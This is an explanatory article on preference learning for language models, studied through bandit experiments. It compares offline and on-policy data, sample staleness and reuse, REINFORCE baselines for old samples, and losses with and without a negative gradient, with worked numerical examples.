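# Bandit experiments for comparing on-policy and offline data in preference learning

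## Preference learning written as a bandit problem

Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection and, usually, to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that was picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

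In offline preference learning, the two responses come from a dataset collected before training, while in on-policy preference learning the model writes them as it trains. Several experiments with language models have found that on-policy data gives better results, but switching from offline to on-policy data tends to change other things in the training run too, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Some researchers have therefore reduced the problem to a bandit, one of the simplest problems in the theory of learning by trial, where they can list every possible response and know exactly how good each one is.

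### Prompts, arms and duels

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and immediately receives the chosen option's reward. The name comes from slot machines, so the options are called "arms" and choosing one is called a "pull". Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) explain in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that the learner has to divide its pulls between arms that have given high rewards so far (exploitation) and arms it knows little about (exploration). In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees a context before each choice, and each arm's reward depends on that context.

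Preference fine-tuning can be written as a bandit problem by treating a whole response as a single choice. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) explicitly treat the user's prompt as the context and the model's response as the arm. A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the complete string of tokens as one action, and no response affects which prompt comes next. The policy, which training adjusts, is then a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) starts from the same formulation, which is still the usual one in theoretical work.

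In an ordinary bandit the learner receives a numerical reward, but a rater who compares two responses reports only which one is better. Bandits with this kind of feedback are older than language models. In 2009 Yue, Broder and colleagues pointed out in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* that people struggle to score the taste of a dish or the quality of a page of search results, but can easily say which of two they prefer. In their problem the learner picks two of K arms in each round and sees only which one won, with some noise. Yue and Joachims developed a companion version for search engines that learn from their users' behaviour, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*.

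Which arms to compare was a central question in research on dueling bandits from the start. The algorithms of Yue and colleagues use a few arms in a great many duels and the rest in only a few. In preference learning, the rule that decides which two responses to draw for comparison is called the sampler. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that the main difference between the two fields is when the labels arrive. In a contextual dueling bandit they arrive while the learner is learning, but preference training of language models typically uses a fixed batch of labelled pairs, which in effect makes offline preference learning a dueling bandit where the learner doesn't choose the duels.

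### From comparisons to a reward

To get from verdicts to something a policy can maximise, most work assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the reward gap between two responses fixes the odds of a duel. This is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, with reward r,

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 0.5 gives the better one about 62 wins in 100, and a gap of 1 about 73. Theoretical papers commonly confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so the worst possible response still beats the best possible one in more than a quarter of their comparisons. The labels in such a problem are therefore noisy, and a learner needs a fair number of them before it can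 rank two arms with any confidence. The odds depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

The assumption is strong because it places all responses to a prompt on a single scale. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that real pairwise preferences may be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations behind RLHF. The first is that scores can replace comparisons. The second is that the reward model, a function that developers fit to the comparisons so that it can score any response, stays accurate for responses that the policy produces later, which may be quite unlike those in the data. An experimenter who writes down the reward function in advance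 can make both approximations hold exactly, or break one on purpose.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training does not simply maximise reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference policy π_ref, which is the policy at the start of preference training:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses that the policy π produces. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that were rare under π_ref. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the distribution it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single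 high-scoring answer. The first reason does not apply when the true reward is known, but *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalised objective as its target to match ordinary practice.

The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a language model, the sum runs over every string the model could write, so even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. For a bandit with three arms, the sum has only three terms and is easy to compute.

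Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the best response is the rarest. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the fourth column of the table. At β = 0.1 the multiplier for C is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and C gets nearly all of the probability.

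| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.033 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.967 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy still gives the worst response 40% of the time, because moving further from the reference policy would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log 20, about 3.0, so the penalty would be 1.5, leaving −0.5. The reference policy has no penalty and an average reward of 0.175. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.41 and a penalty of 0.13, leaving 0.28. A policy can therefore maximise the penalised objective and still fall well short of the highest reward, so it matters whether an experiment reports reward alone or reward minus the penalty.

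### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, turns the formula for the optimum around. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward and obtained

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. When one subtracts one response's reward from another's, the term cancels. What is left is an implied reward that anyone can read off the policy itself,

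r̂(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

and the DPO loss for a pair in which y_w won and y_l lost is

L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. This is the ordinary loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with the policy in the place of the reward model. The three arms confirm it. At the β = 0.5 optimum, C has risen from 0.05 to 0.21, which gives it an implied reward of 0.72, and A has fallen from 0.70 to 0.40, which gives it −0.28. The gap is 1, exactly the true one.

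Each training step on this loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)). At the start the policy equals the reference, so all implied rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight rises towards one as the loser's implied reward increases relative to the winner's, and shrinks as it decreases.

With unlimited comparisons of every pair, DPO would recover the optimum whatever the sampler, but with a finite dataset the source of the pairs matters. Of 100 pairs drawn from the reference policy in the example, on average about 55 consist of the same response twice and carry no information. Another 35 compare A with B, and only about 10 contain C. Of these, about seven compare C with A, two or three compare it with B, and occasionally one contains C twice. The few direct comparisons of C with B are noisy, and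 C has a 38 per cent chance of losing each one. Comparisons with A also help to rank C against B, because the Bradley–Terry model puts all three responses on one scale, but C's position on that scale is still estimated from only nine or ten comparisons. If the pairs came instead from a policy already at the β = 0.5 optimum, about 38 in 100 would contain C. This is the simplest argument for on-policy data, but it has a limit. A policy at the β = 0.1 optimum would draw C twice in about 93 pairs out of 100, and those pairs would carry no information.

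### IPO, PPO, best-of-N and RWR

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is the answer of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to a weakness in DPO. If C happens to win all of its few duels in a small dataset, the DPO loss goes on falling as the implied gap grows, and nothing in the data puts a stop to it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the result as an under-regularised policy, one that may converge to a single deterministic answer. IPO sets a finite target for the gap instead:

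L_IPO = (log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β))².

Once the difference of the two logarithms reaches 1/(2β), widening it further makes the loss worse. (Notation varies. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, print the target as β/2.)

The squared loss corresponds to a different objective, the probability of beating an opponent drawn from some fixed distribution, minus the KL penalty. Its optimum has the same form as before, with the average win rate in place of the reward. Because the opponent distribution is part of this objective, changing the sampler changes the optimum as well as how fast training approaches it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this property to study the sampler and the reference policy as separate quantities. The same β also has different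 effects under different losses. In the three-arm example, with opponents drawn from the reference policy and β = 0.1, the IPO optimum is about (0.34, 0.41, 0.25), while DPO's optimum gives 0.967 to C.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning method used in classic RLHF. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes those that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. It also limits how far each batch can move the policy. Tajwar and colleagues stress that PPO may use one response for several updates, and that it discards responses that have become too atypical of the current policy.

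Best-of-N draws N responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the policy to imitate it. With N = 10 and the example's reference policy, the kept responses are A, B and C in proportions of about 0.03, 0.57 and 0.40. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates all the samples but weights each by exp(r/β). One hundred draws from the reference policy would yield 70 of A, 25 of B and 5 of C. After weighting at β = 0.5, they count as 70, 68 and 37, which matches the proportions of the optimum in the table. If RWR then draws a new batch from the improved policy and applies the same weights again, the factors multiply, and a second full round produces the optimum for β = 0.25. Switching RWR from offline to on-policy data can therefore weaken the penalty even if β stays the same.

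Neither best-of-N nor RWR directly lowers the probability of a response. Bad responses become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. DPO, IPO and PPO do push some responses down, and Tajwar and colleagues call that part of the update the negative gradient. They also say that all these methods aim in theory at the same optimal policy, but would need complete data and unlimited computation to reach it. For IPO this is only approximately true, as the numbers above show, but the shared target explains why most bandit experiments measure how quickly a method reaches a good policy, or how good a policy it reaches on limited data.

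### Three meanings of "online"

The words "online" and "on-policy" are often interchangeable in casual use, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *BPO*. They call a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the current version. Their own algorithm controls how often new samples are collected through F, the number of labelling phases in a run of T training steps. At F = 1, the model that exists before training writes all the responses, so the method is offline. At F = T, the algorithm collects new pairs at every step. At values in between, the policy trains for a while on responses from an earlier version of itself. At F = 2, these responses are up to half a training run old.

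Offline datasets differ in how stale their responses are and in who or what wrote them. The responses may come from the reference policy, an unrelated and stronger model, or people. All of these are offline, but some are further than others from what the policy would generate.

The term "online" can also leave unclear whether the preference labels are new. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, separate the problem of feedback collected only once from that of responses written by another model. A policy can write new responses at every step without getting new judgements on them, as happens in much of RLHF. Tang and colleagues emphasise that the online methods in their comparison get their preference labels from a model trained on the same pairs that the offline methods use. Tajwar and colleagues class such training as a form of offline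 reinforcement learning, since no person sees the new responses. If on-policy sampling helps there, the reason cannot be new information about human preferences. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), by contrast, "greedy online" training sends the current policy's responses to the true preference source in each round, so the learner gets both new responses and new information. It also keeps the data from all earlier rounds when it fits the reward.

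| Set-up | Who writes the responses | Age of the samples | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | Reference policy | Older than the training run | People, once |
| Online IPO in Tang and colleagues | Current policy | New | A model fitted to the old comparisons |
| PPO as Tajwar and colleagues describe it | Current policy | New, then reused for several updates | A reward model fitted to the old comparisons |
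| Xu and colleagues with F = 2 | Reference policy, then the half-trained policy | Up to half a run | A simulated annotator, in both phases |
| Greedy online training | Current policy | All rounds so far | The true preference source, every round |

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how easily these differences occur together. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, offline DPO produced summaries that beat human-written ones 72.0 per cent of the time. With one additional labelling phase and the same total number of pairs, their method reached 80.2 per cent. But the second phase used newer responses and new labels, and the method also changed the reference policy to the half-trained model. Their other runs help to isolate the effect of the reference policy. DPO with new pairs at every step scored 77.2 per cent with a fixed reference and 89.5 per cent with a moving one. None of these runs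 used new responses without new labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The model that labelled the pairs also judged the final summaries, which favours any method that uses it more often.

### Why researchers use a small problem with a known reward

Comparisons between online and offline training of language models have other problems too. Tang and colleagues note that online methods use more computation, for sampling and for an extra reward model, so they compared the methods at equal divergence from the starting policy. Quality is also only estimated, usually by another model.

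In a small bandit, the experimenter knows the reward of every arm and can compute a policy's average reward as a sum, without a judge. The experimenter also knows the optimum and can measure the policy's distance from it at every step. Shi and colleagues give each arm its own parameter. In one part of their analysis, they compute the gradient exactly over all pairs, so random sampling cannot explain a difference between two samplers. Runs take little enough compute to repeat with a dozen settings of β or the batch size.

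A known reward also allows an experiment to omit the reward model. Tajwar and colleagues do this in their bandit to study how the position of the best responses under the reference policy affects learning, without errors from a fitted reward. Every new sample gets its true reward, which an on-policy method does not receive in ordinary RLHF. Any gain from on-policy sampling in that bandit therefore has to come from which policy generated the responses and how recently.

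## How recent the samples must be: a bandit with a hundred tokens

A method that trains only on its current policy's responses has to generate new ones after every update. Generation is slow, so developers would rather produce a large batch of responses and use it for several updates, but the later updates then use samples from an earlier version of the policy. Tajwar and colleagues built a bandit to measure how much this staleness harms learning. They suspected that the harm depends on whether the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often, so they tested two reward functions, one of which favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

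### The reference policy and the two rewards

The vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99. A prompt is a single token and a response is a string of ten, so each prompt has 10²⁰ possible responses. Nobody could list them all, but the experimenters still know the exact reward of each one, because every token has its own reward and a response earns the mean over its ten tokens. The two reward functions are

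R₁(a) = exp(−((a − 70)/10)²) and R₂(a) = exp(−((a − 20)/10)²),

where a is the number of the token. Both are smooth hills with a height of 1. A token five places from the peak earns 0.78, one ten places away earns 0.37, and one thirty places away earns almost nothing. Neither formula involves the prompt, so the best response is always ten copies of token 70 under R₁ and ten copies of token 20 under R₂.

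To build the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred at −0.7 with a scale of 0.4. They clipped the draws to the interval from −1 to 1, divided the interval into 100 equal bins, one per token, and set each token's probability to the share of draws in its bin. The centre of the curve falls at about token 15, where the reward is 0.78 under R₂ and effectively zero under R₁.

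The policy is a small transformer, the same kind of architecture language models use, with 0.9 million parameters. The experimenters first trained it to match the reference distribution. All prompts share its parameters, so an update on one prompt can also change the responses to others, which would not happen in a bandit with a separate parameter for each arm.

Under the Cauchy formula, about 2 per cent of draws fall within five tokens of 70 and about 16 per cent within five tokens of 20. (About 37 per cent of draws fall outside the interval. If the experimenters dropped them, both shares rise by more than half, but the ratio stays at about one to eight.) Best-of-N uses N = 10 in this bandit. Under R₁, about four in five of the first responses contain no token near the peak, and the best of ten usually contains one. By imitating that response, the policy learns to put roughly one token in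 ten near the peak, up from one in fifty. Under R₂, the best of the first ten responses usually has three or four tokens near the peak.

No early sample comes close to the best possible response, because the chance that the reference policy puts all ten tokens near 70 is around one in 10¹⁷. The policy therefore has to improve in stages. Once it puts one token in ten near the peak, some of its new responses will contain three such tokens, and it can learn to imitate those. The old batch contains hardly any such responses, and training on it for longer doesn't add more. Stale samples should therefore do more harm under R₁, where the policy has to change more.

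### Two ways to make samples stale

Tajwar and colleagues describe all their methods with one general algorithm. It collects a batch of B responses, splits the batch into minibatches of a fixed size M, and makes one update on each. If B and M are both 64, every update uses responses from the current policy. If B is 256 and M is still 64, the batch yields four updates, and by the last one the policy has changed three times since generating the responses. The algorithm still uses each response for only one update.

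The experimenters can also keep the batch small and take T gradient steps on it before collecting another. At T = 8, the eighth step uses responses that are seven updates old and that the policy has already trained on seven times. Raising T makes samples older and repeats them, while raising B only makes them older, so comparing the two should show whether repetition itself has an effect.

B and T also differ in how they affect the amount of data used. For a given number of updates, changing B leaves the total number of sampled responses the same, while a run with T = 8 needs only an eighth as many as a run with T = 1. This makes reusing samples attractive, but it also means that a run with a large T may be slow partly because it has less data, and not only because the data is old.

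### Staleness and reuse in the bandit

Tajwar and colleagues ran each bandit experiment with five random seeds and chose the learning rate from ten candidates. For staleness and reuse, they plot reward against update steps and give no table of learning speeds, so readers can see which settings learned faster but not exactly by how much.

With best-of-N under R₁, the policy learned much more slowly when it got new samples less often. The slowdown was substantially milder under R₂. Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that had generated the samples. It peaked higher in runs with less frequent refreshes, which confirms that those runs were training on less representative data. Average reward is a fair measure of progress here because the best-of-N loss in the bandit has no KL penalty, even though their stated goal is the KL-penalised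 objective.

According to the caption and main text, the batch size varied, but according to the appendix, the experimenters kept ten prompts and varied T. If the appendix is right, the runs with staler samples also used fewer responses per update. Each refresh also added new scores from the true reward, not just newer text, so part of the slowdown could come from having less information. The contrast between R₁ and R₂ is more reliable, because the same staleness settings did much more harm under one reward than under the other.

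The reuse experiment used RWR. Taking more steps per batch (T) generally slowed learning, but T = 5 learned faster than T = 2, and T = 10 learned faster than T = 7. Tajwar and colleagues call the trend non-monotonic but do not explain it, and there is no obvious reason for it. With five seeds and candidate learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart, some of the irregularity may well be noise. The curves suggest that a few extra steps on the same batch need not slow learning much.

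### The same question in language models

Tajwar and colleagues then designed three tasks for language models in which the true reward depends only on the length of the response. Unlike in the bandit, the policy trains against a fitted reward model, so on-policy sampling adds new responses but no new preference judgements. They measure the length of the policy's responses to see how well it performs under the true reward.

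| Task | Preferred response | Source of the preference data | Closest bandit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Similar to the reference policy | R₁ |
| Mode Length | The one nearer the average length, 203 | Similar to the reference policy | R₂ |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | 95% cut to short lengths, 5% from the reference policy | R₁, with poor overlap between data and policy |

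The main experiments used PPO with minibatches of 64 and batches of 64, 128, 192 or 256. On Min Length, smaller batches led to shorter responses, and the reward model's score rose faster with batches of 64 and 128 than with the two larger sizes. On Mode Length, batch size made no significant difference. Smaller batches also did better on Skew Length, where the gaps in the reward model's score were much larger than on Min Length.

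RWR and REINFORCE gave broadly similar results. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO that uses each sample for a single update. Some runs with newer samples were unstable, including on Mode Length, where instability accounted for most of the differences between batch sizes.

The prediction from the bandit held across three algorithms and with a fitted reward model in place of the true reward. But Mode Length is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the reference policy already writes responses of about the right length, which leaves little to learn and little for stale samples to slow down. In the bandit, the policy has much more to gain under R₂, because its average reward starts well below 1. The milder slowdown under R₂ is therefore better evidence that policies can tolerate old samples when good responses are common.

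Tajwar and colleagues ran a more realistic test with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Their reference policy, the language model Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses per prompt, and a separate "gold" reward model labeled the better one in place of human raters. With the minibatch size fixed, larger batches gave lower gold reward for both RWR and REINFORCE.

This agrees with the bandit experiment's prediction for R₁. AlpacaFarm has no version in which the best responses are already common, so it cannot test the other half of the prediction. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to resemble R₁ anyway, because earlier work found that preference labels tend to favour much longer responses. This moves the peak of the reward away from what people, and models trained on their text, usually write.

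Reusing samples did less harm than using large batches. On Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight steps per batch as with one. Best-of-N did better with two steps than with one, but got worse with many more. On Skew Length, two or four steps were better than one, but PPO became unstable at eight.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of sample reuse to its clipping rule. PPO computes the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If earlier steps have already moved this ratio past a fixed limit in the direction set by the reward, the response stops contributing to the update. Best-of-N has no such limit, so each extra step makes the selected responses more likely and pulls the policy back towards the older one that generated them, leaving less room to explore better responses. This is a plausible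 explanation of the difference between the two methods, but it doesn't explain why PPO did worse with large batches, since the same clipping rule applied there and the samples were at most three updates old.

### The baseline and old samples

If samples can't always be new, the loss might be adjusted to suit old ones. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues studied an adjustment that needs only one number in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They point out that some staleness is unavoidable, because a reward can take minutes or hours when it depends on human feedback or running code.

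REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline V:

average of (r(y) − V) · ∇log π(y).

Responses that earn more than the baseline V become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. When the samples come from the current policy, V has no effect on the expected update. The policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) over its own responses is zero, and so is V times that average. The baseline only makes the updates less noisy, and it is usually set to the average reward.

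The argument fails for samples from an older policy μ. The average of ∇log π(y) over μ's responses is generally not zero, and it points towards imitating μ. Lowering V by 0.1 therefore pulls the policy towards μ with a weight of 0.1, and raising V pushes it away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) rewrites the method in this way, as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the older policy's responses.

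Arnal and colleagues call the method Asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE, because V controls how much the policy learns from successes and from failures. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the policy imitates correct answers and ignores the rest when V = 0, and learns only from mistakes when V = 1. Their intuition is that a policy can learn from its own failures but has less to gain from those of another policy, which it might never have produced. If so, the baseline V should be lower for older samples.

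They worked out what happens if training on μ's responses continues indefinitely, for a policy with a separate logit (an adjustable score) for each response. Write V_μ for the average reward of μ. The expected change in the logit of response y is then proportional to

μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V)π(y).

The first term never changes, because it depends only on the old data. When V is below V_μ, the second term pushes each response's logit down, and more strongly as the response becomes more likely. At V = V_μ the second term is zero, so every logit changes at a constant rate and the response with the largest value of μ(y)(r(y) − V) eventually takes all of the probability. That response need not be the best one, because a response with a lower reward can have a larger value if it was more common under μ. When V is above V_μ, the second term changes sign and raises the logits of likely responses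 the most, so the outcome depends on the starting policy.

The three responses from the previous section (rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) show the effect. When all samples come from the reference policy, the formula gives the following limits. The last column shows C's probability after six full rounds, each sampling from the policy produced by the previous one.

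| Baseline V | A | B | C | Average reward | C after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.596 | 0.319 | 0.085 | 0.245 | 0.474 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.928 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.567 | 0.899 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

At V = −1, the policy hardly moves in a single round because the pull towards imitation is so strong. At V = 0.15, it settles on B. Later rounds can then only sample B, so the policy can never recover the best response. This happens at any baseline of 0.125 or more, a threshold below the average reward of 0.175.

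Arnal and colleagues prove the corresponding general results. As long as V is below V_μ, a round of training never lowers the average reward. Repeated rounds reach the best response only if V is below a second, lower threshold, but a very low V slows progress. A developer wouldn't know the second threshold in advance, because it depends on the rewards of responses that the old policy rarely gives.

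*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the lower baseline differently. Under certain regularity conditions, lowering the baseline has the same effect as pessimism, a standard precaution in offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of possible reward functions, so it is less likely to overrate responses that the data hardly cover.

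### A hundred arms

Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a bandit with 100 arms and no prompts. They drew each arm's expected reward at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy, which supplies the samples, gave each arm about 10 per cent more probability than the one before it, regardless of reward. The last ten arms therefore had about 63 per cent of the total probability. They calculated each update exactly from the full distribution, so there was no sampling noise.

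The behaviour policy had an average reward of about 0.54, and the best arm earned 0.999. In a single long round of training, reward generally improved as V rose towards just below 0.54, but no setting exceeded about 0.89. The final policy still used many arms when V was just below 0.54, but only one when V was 0.54 or higher.

They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps each, updating the behaviour policy after every round. Policies with V below the original average improved from round to round, while those with V at or above it settled on a mediocre arm in the first round and stayed there. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just under the critical value, ended with lower reward than baselines of 0.5 or less, as the second threshold predicts. A developer judging by the first round alone would probably have chosen one of the higher baselines.

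This bandit isolates the effect of the loss better than the one used by Tajwar and colleagues, because all runs get exact updates and refresh their samples equally often. But it does not vary the age of the samples separately, and it has no fully on-policy run for comparison. It can show which baseline suits old data, but not how much of the advantage of new data a good baseline recovers.

### Llama and Qwen on mathematics problems

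Arnal and colleagues ran their main language-model experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school-level problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so there were no preference labels and no reward model. They updated the policy that wrote the answers only once every 250 training steps. Average reward differs from problem to problem, so a single fixed V would be too high for some and too low for others. They therefore set V for each problem to the average reward of eight sampled answers plus a small shift, δV. The critical value is then δV = 0 for every problem.

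With δV = −0.1 and four correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.1 and each wrong one −0.9. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets +0.1, so the policy imitates them slightly, because the pull towards the old policy applies to all of its answers, even the wrong ones.

Training accuracy tended to improve as δV rose towards zero from below, and so did test accuracy, though less strongly. At δV = 0, accuracy collapsed near the end of training, and with positive values it collapsed sooner. In a further test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, all seven runs at δV = 0 collapsed, while seven runs at δV = −0.1 were more stable. Experiments with a smaller Llama model and with a larger set of competition problems gave similar results. The sudden change at the average reward, which the theory predicts for a single problem with a separate parameter for each response, also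 appeared in models that share their parameters across thousands of problems.

The consequences were worse than in the bandit, where a policy that settles on one arm can still earn a decent reward. A language model has to answer many problems, and the policies' diversity fell faster at higher baselines. *ASymPO* (2026) describes another mechanism that may contribute to instability when generation and training run in parallel. Subtracting a group's average reward makes the positive and negative weights sum to zero, but each weight multiplies a log-probability under the current policy. With old samples, the log-probabilities of good and bad answers can be on different scales. If the average negative log-probability per token is 0.3 for the good answers and 2 for the bad ones, the bad answers dominate the loss.

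Arnal and colleagues recommend a δV of about −0.1. With old samples, they also report faster training and higher final accuracy than GRPO, a widely used method that judges each answer against the average of its group. They say that definitive conclusions on both points would need larger experiments. Their method does not correct for how far the policy has moved since it generated a sample, and they leave combining it with such corrections to later work. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, developed at about the same time, does correct for this, using an asymmetric form of importance sampling, which reweights each response by its probability ratio. It reports stable training on mathematics problems even without a KL penalty.

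The 250 steps between refreshes are far more than the four updates per batch that Tajwar and colleagues made with their largest PPO batches, but the number of steps is a poor measure of staleness because the policy may move a long way in one step or hardly at all. Arnal and colleagues trained the larger Llama model at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸, lower than any that Tajwar and colleagues tried for PPO (their lowest was 10⁻⁷). The KL divergence that Tajwar and colleagues tracked in their bandit would give a better comparison, since it measures how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the samples.

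## Lowering the probability of losing responses: offline and on-policy losses compared

The experiments on staleness varied the age of the samples and kept each method's loss the same. A developer with only a fixed dataset can still choose the loss, including the important choice of whether to only imitate the better responses or also directly lower the probability of the worse ones. Tajwar and colleagues compared both kinds of loss in their hundred-token bandit, first with offline data alone and then with on-policy data.

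### Four losses on offline data

For each prompt, the experimenters drew ten responses from the reference policy and scored them with the true reward. They collected no further data and trained each method for 100 gradient steps.

| Loss | How it uses the ten responses | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Imitates the best one and ignores the other nine | No |
| RWR | Imitates all ten, with weights that grow exponentially with reward | No |
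| Best-of-N with an added term | Imitates the best one and pushes the other nine down | Yes |
| IPO | Compares every pair, up to 45 per prompt | Yes |

The loss with the added term is

L = −log π(y_best | x) + Σ log π(y_j | x),

where the sum runs over the nine other responses. A log-probability can fall without limit, and so can this loss, so the experimenters stopped pushing a response down once its probability fell below a threshold. In IPO, they set β to 0.05. The target for the gap between winner and loser is then 1/(2β) = 10, which means multiplying the winner's odds against the loser by about 22,000. The better response always wins its comparison in this experiment, so the labels have none of the noise of the Bradley–Terry model.

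IPO and best-of-N with the added term both learned better policies than plain best-of-N and RWR. Under R₁, where the reference policy rarely gives good responses, IPO also earned more reward for a given divergence from the reference. The added term improved best-of-N considerably under both reward functions and brought it close to IPO. Under R₂, where good responses are more common, IPO's lead over RWR was smaller.

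The two versions of best-of-N make the cleanest comparison because they use the same samples and imitate the same response. But the added term uses nine responses that the plain version discards, so some of the gain may come from using more of the data.

The imitation losses also can't reach as high a reward, because under R₁ even the best of ten reference responses typically has only about one token near the peak. IPO doesn't have this limit, because it learns what distinguishes winners from losers. If tokens near 70 appear more often in winners, IPO can keep making them more likely in every position.

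Offline IPO reached an average reward of 0.82 under R₁. The best of 1,000 responses from the reference policy would usually have only two or three tokens near the peak and a reward of around 0.3. The policy therefore learned to produce responses that were probably far better than any it was trained on. Such extrapolation is unusually safe in this bandit because each token adds to the reward independently of the others. In a language model, exaggerating whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones could easily make an answer worse.

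Tajwar and colleagues also tried a version in which each response is a single token. Under R₂, best-of-N beat IPO. They suggest that imitation works well enough when there are so few possible responses, and a rough calculation supports this. About 16 per cent of the reference policy's tokens fall within five places of the R₂ peak, so the best of ten draws falls within that range more than 80 per cent of the time, and imitating it already gives a high reward. In the ten-token version, the best of ten responses has only three or four tokens near the peak, so IPO has much more room to improve on it.

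### The same loss with on-policy data

Online IPO draws new responses from the current policy after a set number of gradient steps, ranks them by the true reward and discards the old ones. It learned faster than offline IPO under both reward functions and ended with a better policy. Tajwar and colleagues give the final rewards and running times for R₁:

| Method | Data | Negative gradient | Average reward | Hours to converge |
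|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Offline | Yes | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| RWR | On-policy | No | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| PPO | On-policy | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| IPO | On-policy | Yes | 0.92 | 0.12 |

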